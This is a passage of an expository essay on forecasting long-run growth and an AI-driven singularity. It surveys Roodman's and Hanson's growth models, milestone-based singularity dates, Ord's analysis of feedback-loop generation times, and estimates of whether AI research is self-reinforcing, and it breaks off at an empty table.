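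These numbers also affect how we interpret the absence of visible aliens. If 1,000 civilizations had arisen near enough for us to see them expand, and each had a 1% chance of starting a lasting, visible expansion, the odds against seeing none would be about 23,000 to 1. The chance per civilization would have to fall to about 0.1% for an empty sky to be unsurprising. Expanding civilizations might be hard to detect, as the 2026 proposal suggests, but they would have to compete successfully with any that used more energy. Ćirković takes the absence of galactic empires as weak support for city-states. This inference works only if civilizations are common, because if hardly any have arisen, we would expect an empty sky whether they turn inward or expand.

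## What the historical record of growth shows

Forecasts of our civilization's growth have to start from its own past, because we have no other civilization to observe. Researchers have fitted three shapes to that past, and each implies a different future. On a hyperbola, growth keeps speeding up until it reaches some limit, probably within decades. On a staircase, the growth rate stays level for a long time and then jumps, so steady growth today is weak evidence about how near the next jump is. On an S-curve, growth speeds up in the first half and slows down in the second, and people alive now may be living through the fastest change there will ever be.

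Nobody disputes that growth sped up. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 1 took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The acceleration then stopped, with the doubling that ended in 1995 taking 20 years and the next one more than 20. The main difference between the three shapes is how each accounts for those last two doublings.

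### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) tests the hyperbola more strictly than earlier work did. Roodman worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how seriously to take the idea of explosive growth. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The estimates rise from $1.6 billion in 1990 prices (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion.

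In simplified form, his equation for output Y is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

The constant s sets the overall pace of growth, and δ accounts for depreciation. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, and the growth exponent p is 1 + B. Earlier authors mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated deviations from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth, so one plague can delay that growth by centuries. Each run of the model is an alternative history. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, shows twenty of them. In one, output goes to infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000.

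The best fit has B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Starting from 2019, half the runs reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of avoiding a singularity came out at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make one merely possible. That figure is valid only if the equation holds forever, which Roodman doesn't believe it will. Adding three much older estimates, reaching back to a million BC, moved the median date to 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used one figure per decade or one per year after 1950.

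Roodman tested whether any period broke with earlier growth by fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the model's runs, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. This is evidence against Nielsen's claim that a single smooth curve covers the whole of history and that no take-off ever occurred.

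The recent shortfall is large. If output had followed a smooth curve with the same exponent, reaching infinity in 2047, it would have multiplied by about 2.6 between 2000 and 2019 and would have been growing at about 6.5% a year by 2019. It only doubled. The forecast has also moved later. When Roodman stopped his data in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047. If growth continues like this, the predicted date will move back by about a year every year.

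The model does much worse with income per head, which hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply. When the model is fitted to those figures and started in 10,000 BC, the typical run reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

Roodman replies that steady growth is what needs explaining. He shows that growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate in an economy where output pays for machines, people, skills and research, and all of these raise output. Standard theories get a constant rate by assuming that some input, such as population, grows at a constant rate. Yet American income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. He concludes that the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from the longer trend.

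Still, two centuries of steady growth are evidence, even if theory explains them poorly. One partial explanation is that the link between output and population has broken. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models in which acceleration depends on that link are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880.

Even if a hyperbola correctly describes past growth, it does not determine how growth will end. In one version of his model, Roodman included natural resources that production uses up. Growth still took off, but the resources then ran down so quickly that output fell to zero.

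### Hanson's growth modes

A sequence of exponential periods fits the nineteenth-century surge and the steady growth since then more naturally than a hyperbola does. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divides two million years of output into three such periods, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, which takes eight or nine doublings. At the hunting rate, nine doublings take two million years, the whole length of Hanson's series.

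Farming output doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output 144 times as fast as farming output. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. If the industrial mode began between 1765 and 1860, output has doubled six or seven times since then. If the mode lasts eight or nine doublings of 20 years each, the next one will begin between about 2040 and 2080. Hanson says only that the pattern, which is based on just two past transitions, "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

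A doubling time of 6.3 years corresponds to growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. The shortest doubling in the list above took 15 years. In Hanson's fit, industry complements farming, which makes the changeover gradual, so 6.3 years is a constant in the equation and not an observed rate. Using 15 years instead, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. An earlier fit, which Hanson (1998) announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave between one month and four years. Any of these would transform the economy, but a forecast that ranges from nine days to four years is too wide to show much about what the change would be like.

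According to Sandberg, Hanson's modes fit the data better than a hyperbola does. A better fit is expected, because three exponentials need at least six constants and a hyperbola needs only three. Roodman notes that a series of ever faster modes would also lead to a singularity. If each mode took about a hundredth of the time of the one before, all the modes after the industrial one would fit into two or three years. The two models differ in how much warning they give. On a hyperbola, growth should already be well above its present rate, whereas with a series of modes the growth rate looks flat until just before the next mode begins.

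The pattern also does not explain what causes a step. Hanson suggests a possible cause in a separate economic model, which Sandberg also describes. In this model, once machines can replace workers instead of just helping them, factories can produce additional workers as fast as there is demand for them, and the economy doubles in months.

### How much of the record is guesswork

Both models depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman took most of his early population estimates from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different scholars' totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they have copied and adjusted one another's work. One database gives an uncertainty of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

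For earlier periods, researchers estimate population by multiplying the area they think people lived in by an assumed number of people per square kilometre. Hanson preferred a published estimate of half a million people for the period between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. When Roodman checked the paper it came from, he found that its figures for area and density multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to its author, Kenneth Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

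Estimating output also requires a figure for income per head, where the gaps are wider. DeLong inferred income per head from population growth, using a relationship that held between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. The two may have been connected quite differently in the far poorer world to which he applied it. His method gives a rise in income per head of about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, but Angus Maddison, whose estimates most economists start from, later concluded that it fell slightly. Roodman's series has a similar weakness, because he assumes that income per head rose and fell with population between Maddison's dates. His series therefore shows world income per head dropping after the Black Death, although historians think that the survivors in Europe became richer.

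These errors have little effect on Roodman's date. When he lowered the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, the median moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way gave 2043. The date depends mainly on recent figures, which are good. But moving all the old figures in the same direction can't reveal a jump that the estimates have smoothed over. Filling a thousand-year gap by assuming gradual change makes history look more like a hyperbola and less like a series of jumps, so the record is poor evidence for deciding between the two.

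### How shrinking intervals become a date

Other writers avoid output altogether and count turning points. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains a graph called "Countdown to Singularity", which shows how long ago each major event in evolution and technology happened and how long the next one took to arrive. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov made similar comparisons, and their names are attached to a formula that Sergey Dobrolyubov (2019) sets out in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*:

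tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of event n, T is the length of the whole period, and each interval between events is 1/α as long as the one before. After event n, the time left until t* is T/αⁿ, so the remaining time shrinks by a factor of α with each event. Infinitely many events therefore fit before t*. The time left after the latest event is the latest interval divided by α − 1.

The last four events on Panov's list are the rise of printing and manufacture (about 1500), steam and electricity (about 1835), the information revolution (1950) and the collapse of the communist bloc (1991). The intervals between them are 335, 115 and 41 years, so each is about 2.8 or 2.9 times shorter than the one before. If the intervals keep shrinking by a factor of 2.8, all the remaining ones add up to 41/1.8, or about 23 years, which puts the singularity in 2014. Panov used all twenty events on the list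 and got 2004.

The formula describes a hyperbola. The number of events per year is one divided by the interval, which equals C/(t* − t), where C is α/(α − 1). Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted that curve to a list of 27 milestones by the forecaster Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had used for one of his graphs. The list runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The best fit had C at 2.05 and t* at 2029. With C at 2, milestones come once in a thousand years when t* is 2,000 years away, once a century when it is 200 years away, and every five years when it is ten years away. For Panov's list, Korotayev found a C of 1.89 and a date of 2027. Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate of events.

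### Three readings of the same milestones

Modis had drawn the opposite conclusion from his own list. According to Sandberg, Modis assumed that an event adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows, and then looked for the curve that best fit the total. He found an S-curve with its midpoint, where growth is fastest, around 2000. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade. Modis responded by criticizing Kurzweil's method.

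The same milestones have therefore supported an S-curve, an exponential and a hyperbola. Korotayev shows that a hyperbola fits the rate of events much better than an exponential, but his comparison doesn't establish whether the hyperbola is better than Modis's S-curve, which describes accumulated complexity rather than the rate of events.

Korotayev agrees with Modis about the future. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a fuller version of the analysis, he treats t* as a sign of an inflection, after which change gradually slows. He reasons from population, which followed the same formula towards nearly the same date (von Foerster's 2026) but left the curve in the early 1970s, decades before it was due to reach infinity. He thinks technology has begun to slow down too, and cites David LePoire, who attributes the slowdown to costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries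 in physics and the expense of protecting the environment.

The fitted curve doesn't support this reading, because a hyperbola has no inflection point. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and that reason doesn't obviously apply to inventions. The low output figures Roodman found for the years since 1990 are better evidence for Korotayev's view than the milestones are, but they fit a flat stretch of Hanson's staircase equally well.

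### Who chooses the events

Korotayev at first distrusted both lists. He changed his mind because they produced nearly the same curve, although Modis and Panov had worked separately and had no sources in common. Modis used works in English and Panov used mostly Russian ones, and they gave the same name and date to almost no event except the origin of life.

However, both men were looking back from about the year 2000. Sandberg warns that people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, and that they can easily pick events that fit their expectations, even unconsciously. The bias toward recent events can produce a hyperbola by itself. Suppose someone chooses about three events from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the beginning. The gaps between events will then shrink in proportion to how long ago the events happened, and the curve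 will go to infinity close to the year they made the list. Modis's milestones have almost exactly this spacing.

If the bias is real, a list of events compiled from an ancient viewpoint should give a singularity date in ancient times. Korotayev once tried this, partly as a joke, with events from classical antiquity. According to Dobrolyubov, the resulting "Korotayev-Archimedes singularity" fell in AD 115.

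The excellent fit is also less impressive than it looks. Modis's intervals range from 6 billion years to 45 years, and across that range a large error barely affects the fit. For example, his dates put 1.65 million years between the first stone tools and the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, but the curve gives only 1.07 million.

Extending the curve for Panov's list gives further turning points in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and several more during 2026. Anyone could suggest inventions to match those dates, so the forecast can't be proved wrong unless forecasters decide beforehand what counts as a turning point.

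Dobrolyubov objects that the lists give unlike events equal weight. The appearance of primates, the first cities and the arrival of electricity each count as one event, so the invention of the internet counts as much as the beginning of farming. He adds that the later periods on Panov's list come from European history rather than world history. Greece and Rome also went from small farming communities to city-states and then to large commercial societies, and much of what they achieved was lost when they collapsed. Future historians might give the last few centuries of Western history fewer entries than we do.

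His own list contains only one kind of event, the first time that people formed a unified society of a larger type. It has villages at 10,000 BC, chiefdoms at 8000 BC, complex chiefdoms at 5000 BC, city-states at 3000 BC, territorial states at 1500 BC and a nation, Roman Italy, at 27 BC. He fits a straight line to these dates:

T(n) = −11,214 + 1,893n

T is the year of transition number n. Transitions come at a constant rate, about one every 1,900 years, rather than accelerating toward infinity. The seventh, to a society on the scale of a whole civilization, such as a united Europe, falls in 2037. The eighth, to a single global society, falls in AD 3930. Dobrolyubov calls this a singularity only in the sense of a change in the nature of society.

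The table compares his result with the others, along with one by Gerald Hawkins, who according to Sandberg worked from only five events.

| List | Fitted shape | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's 27 milestones | S-curve | about 2000 (fastest change) |
| Modis's 27 milestones | hyperbola | 2029 |
| Panov's 20 turning points | shrinking intervals | 2004 |
| Panov's 20 turning points | hyperbola | 2027 |
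| Hawkins's 5 "mindsteps" | shrinking intervals | 2053 |
| Dobrolyubov's 6 enlargements of society | straight line | 3930 |

AD 3930 is no more certain than the other dates. Dobrolyubov gave some events more weight than others, and a line that weights all six equally reaches number eight in about 4590. He also assumes that Western civilization will collapse or stall before it can unite the world. If it doesn't, he expects the global society within 250 to 500 years. The steady pace also depends on leaving out the first entry in his table, bands of hunters and gatherers in 40,000 BC. He excludes it because he thinks that societies developed by a different mechanism at that stage. Including it makes the sequence accelerate again, because the first interval is then 30,000 years and none of the later ones is longer than 3,000.

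## Why a feedback loop may speed up without reaching a singularity

Events can keep speeding up without converging on a date. On Panov's list of turning points, each interval is about a third as long as the one before, so all the intervals still to come add up to only 23 years. If the intervals instead shrank to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of the first one, and so on, their total would grow without limit. The fractions can be grouped as 1/2, then 1/3 + 1/4, then 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8, with twice as many fractions in each new group. Every group adds up to at least 1/2 and there are infinitely many groups, so events would come faster and faster forever without reaching a singularity.

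Ord shows that the same distinction applies to AI that helps build better AI. Such a loop could speed up enormously, but he argues that a finite-time singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle takes can probably shrink only so far.

### The time it takes to reach infinity

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, but that is a feature of this one formula. Ord starts from a more general equation, in which the growth of capability A can be any function of its current level, as long as it is always positive:

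dA/dt = f(A)

Growing by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If A grows at rate f(A) from a starting level A₀, the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. A therefore reaches a singularity if and only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = kA^p, it is finite whenever p is above 1. For p = 1, the time needed to reach a level A is log(A/A₀)/k, which grows without limit as A increases, so there is no singularity.

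Now let f(A) = kA·log A. Write u for log A, so that du = dA/A and the integral becomes ∫ du/(ku). The time needed to reach a level A is then

t = (1/k) × [log(log A) − log(log A₀)]

The double logarithm rises very slowly but has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. Solving for A gives A = A₀^(e^(kt)), a double exponential. Once A is large, successive doubling times shrink roughly like the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and like them add up to infinity.

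Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids the infinity, and he thought that long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. Ord describes how the equation could arise in AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because ideas spill over between them, progress is proportional to A·log A.

The range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, though. Multiplying by log A a second time, so that f(A) = kA(log A)², brings the singularity back. Duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily slow growth to exponential or below. Ord would give double-exponential growth little weight if feedback were instant.

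### Why each loop's duration matters

Feedback always takes time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough, but in AI research one pass through the loop can take months or years.

Suppose that each loop adds A² to A, starting from 1. The smooth version, dA/dt = A² with time counted in loops, becomes infinite in the time one loop takes. The stepped version has only reached 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, with roughly twice as many digits each time. If a loop takes three months, 40 loops fit into ten years, and A ends up with about 220 billion digits. It is still finite, because 40 finite gains can't add up to infinity. Larger finite gains or shorter loops would not change that, as long as the loops never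 became shorter than some fixed minimum.

A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero, and fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. Ord states the exact conditions as a theorem. A reaches a finite-time singularity if and only if:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up to an infinite total

If the generation times have an infinite total, only a finite number of loops finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, however many loops there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, A passes any given level after a finite number of loops, and every loop finishes before a fixed date, so A passes every level by that date.

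A loop that fails either condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. If the nth trip around a loop lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth trip takes it to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. This loop has no singularity, because its trip times add up to infinity. If the nth trip instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, the loop does have a singularity, after about 101 years, but it takes 64 years to add the first 100 to A. Knowing whether a loop has a singularity therefore tells us very little about how fast it grows over any period that people would care about.

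Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. When each loop adds A² and takes three months, the time A needs to double roughly halves with every loop. This does not produce a singularity, because the number of doublings per loop roughly doubles while each loop still takes three months.

Progress in discrete steps does not by itself prevent a singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as capability rises. If all improvements are the same size, the average wait for the next one shrinks by a fixed percentage each time, and a singularity is certain whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1.

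A separate model adds a fixed delay between finding an improvement and putting it to work, which removes the singularity for any value of r. With a three-month delay, the AI researchers at work during the next three months come from systems that already exist, so their number is finite and they make finite progress. If r is 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months with this delay, so growth is again double-exponential. Without the delay, the same value of r gives a singularity after about 17 months in the smooth version of the model.

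This proof assumes that all feedback from the AI workforce is delayed, so it does not cover a system that also has an instant feedback channel. Some feedback loops in AI research are very fast.

### Loops from seconds to decades

The fastest feedback loops take seconds. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the prompts, tools and code around the model) and immediately try the new version. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades.

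Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its scaffold would probably get somewhat better and then stop improving. Further progress would need a better model, and therefore a slower loop. Ord's view that a singularity is unlikely depends on this judgement about AI, which is not part of the theorem.

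Training time is the most obvious limit on how short each round of improvement can be, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson pointed out that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. AI systems could continue to shorten them, so progress could keep accelerating.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that software has to double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. If developers have to retrain each new model from scratch, doubling the overall pace also requires halving the length of a training run. They can do that by using one doubling of efficiency to shorten the run instead of making the model more capable, provided they can spread the work over enough chips.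 They then need six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, they would need two, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

That calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over the research. If the takeover is sudden, and runs still last 100 days when software is already improving ten times as fast as today, the delay is much longer. Davidson modelled this case in a simple spreadsheet, and the table gives the resulting number of months until capability becomes infinite.

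| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Even the top row assumes faster acceleration than his central estimate of five doublings. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs get much shorter beforehand or AI systems find large improvements that need no retraining. Chan and colleagues mention continuing to improve the same model after its main training run as one workaround, but they have no direct evidence of how much improvement this could produce.

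All of these calculations reach infinity, which seems to contradict Ord. This happens because the spreadsheet models the AI as being retrained continuously, with no minimum time between versions, and the calculation that halves training time after every six doublings lets the halving continue forever. In practice there would be a limit to how short training runs could get. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software could improve about a trillionfold, which is 40 doublings. At six doublings per halving, that would shorten a 100-day run to about one day.

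### From human speed to machine speed

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, an intelligence explosion would go through phases. In Ord's account, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of their work, each loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth becomes super-exponential. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at the pace of machines. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

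For example, suppose that each loop doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum loop time, infinitely many loops would fit into exactly ten years, and capability would become infinite. Now suppose that no loop can take less than a month. The first 24 loops are unchanged, taking just over nine years and raising capability about 17-million-fold. After that, capability doubles every month, reaching about nine billion times its starting level by the end of year ten. If capability cannot exceed a trillion times its starting level, growth has to stop little more than six months later.

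Growth settles into an exponential at machine speed only if every loop multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord finds plausible but does not prove. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the time per loop reached its floor. If the percentage gain per loop kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential even with a fixed time per loop, as it does in Li and colleagues' model when r is above 1. A floor on loop time rules out a singularity, but the returns to research still determine how fast capability grows once the floor is reached.

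### When the infinity comes from the scale

Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on how people measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But each gain of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Ord points out that a singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale such as Elo, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. It would disappear on a scale with an upper limit, where no value can go to infinity.

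Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The system makes one mistake in every 10 tasks at first, one in 20 after five months, one in 100 after nine months, and none after ten. The average number of tasks between failures follows an exact hyperbola with a singularity in month ten, but this singularity only means that the system has stopped making mistakes.

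Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. The first mathematical description contained an infinity at the event horizon, and they took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a system can do reliably enough, measured in hours of a human professional's time. This time horizon is one of the most popular measures of AI progress, and it has grown exponentially or faster. If it went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable at routine computer work like the tasks in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Ord also doubts that such reliability would shorten generation times much, because the time horizon measures how long a system can work, not how quickly.

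Computing efficiency is a more natural measure of an intelligence explosion, but it could also rise without limit while some abilities lagged. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. More computing power may not help with tasks that lack such a check.

### What a finite record can show

If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that, the standard equation predicts a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Whether there is a singularity depends on growth at arbitrarily high levels of capability, which no finite record covers. Ord therefore treats a measured growth exponent above 1 as evidence for a singularity, but not proof. A measured exponent below 1 doesn't rule one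 out either. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how far and how fast these are falling.

Even distinguishing acceleration from steady growth could take most of the time before a singularity. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and must choose between steady exponential growth and an acceleration of known strength. They allow a 5% risk of error and again use an r of 1.39. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers know far less than this one. The test also leaves out double-exponential growth, so a result favoring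 acceleration would not show that a singularity was coming.

Even if a singularity is certain, its date is hard to predict. When r is uncertain but known to be above 1, the average wait is infinite, because values barely above 1 give extremely long waits. In Li and colleagues' illustration, which is based on a published range for r, half of the waits are under about 17 months, but 7% exceed ten years.

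### How much a finite speed-up could matter

Ord stresses that his result does not mean AI research would be safe or manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

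Many of the dangers require only fast progress, not infinite growth. Larger jumps between models would give society fewer chances to learn from the harm that weaker ones do, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much bigger lead in capability. Defences might also fall behind threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

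## Whether AI research now feeds on itself strongly enough

How much AI can speed up its own development depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research effort, but each discovery makes further discoveries harder. Many sceptics expect the second effect to outweigh the first, and some add that no amount of AI labour can replace the computing power that experiments need. Economists and outside evaluators have tried to estimate both effects.

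### Ideas that get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) makes the philosophical case for scepticism. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip companies kept up their usual pace of improvement from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself, and that even a slow decline would have a large effect over many rounds of self-improvement.

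But the AI workforce also grows over those rounds, and Thorstad's chip example shows why that matters. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. The returns to research, r, were therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If AI had done all the research, and each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the AI workforce, progress would have accelerated despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity. The objection is stronger for AI software, where estimates of r are much closer to 1.

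Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and this argument is stronger. Estimates of r come from past improvements, so they can't show that r will stay above 1 until machines surpass people as far as people surpass mice.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas apply the argument about diminishing returns to AI. According to Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics blog, they compared AI progress with research spending and found that progress had accelerated, but each unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model, which suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

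*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as it becomes more expensive. If a company triples its spending and progresses one and a half times as fast, each unit of progress costs twice as much. Garicano and Imas's comparison therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but it does suggest that companies have been paying for much of the acceleration, which could end when the money runs out.

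### Whether AI researchers can replace computing power

A company can make many copies of an AI researcher, but they all need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while experiments and other runs used the rest.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, σ. A standard formula for research effort R, with equal weight on both inputs, is

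R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments. Both start at 1. The table shows what happens to R when AI multiplies labour and computing power stays the same. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(LE).)

| Elasticity of substitution σ | R with 100 times the labour | R with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
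| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

If σ is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a million achieves little more than multiplying it by a hundred, because the supply of chips limits what they can do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

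Nobody knows whether experiments must get bigger as the leading models do. The gains in experimental efficiency that Eth and Davidson expect will help if small experiments predict how an idea works in a large model. If only experiments near full size are informative, and the leading models keep growing, each experiment will use more of the available chips.

Larger models may also be necessary to benefit from new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. As an extreme illustration, they suppose that capability equals training compute T multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency A or T, whichever is smaller. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and further improvements add nothing. In that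 case, past progress would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them, and might have looked for different ones if the supply of chips had been fixed.

Extra copies may also be less useful than the researchers they replace. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. More agents finished a large number of problems sooner, but the gain in solving harder problems shrank very quickly as agents were added. He bases his view on few experiments and expects to revise it as more appear.

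Data could become another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write mathematics problems, keep those whose answers are verified as correct, and use them for training. This works less well in areas where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Loop strength as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stopped growing. The answer depends on how strongly each part of the loop responds to the one before. They measure each response as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities together.

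Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, each 1% gain in capability adds 0.3% to research effort, and each 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms another 1.2% more efficient. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.72. An initial efficiency gain of 1% leads to a further 0.72%, then 0.52%, and so on, until the gains fade. If each 1% gain in capability added 0.45% to effort instead, the strength would be 1.08 and each gain would be larger than the last. The threshold r = 1 applies to the special case in which AI does all the research and effort rises in step with efficiency.

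Cunningham and colleagues apply the test to real models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so r is about 1. In Epoch AI's data, each extra point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more computing power, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop would therefore sustain itself if one extra point raised research effort by about 15%.

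They estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

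Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was put. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is uncertain too, with published estimates for large models ranging from 2.5 to 10 times. Putting these figures into the same formula gives the following loop strengths:

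| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
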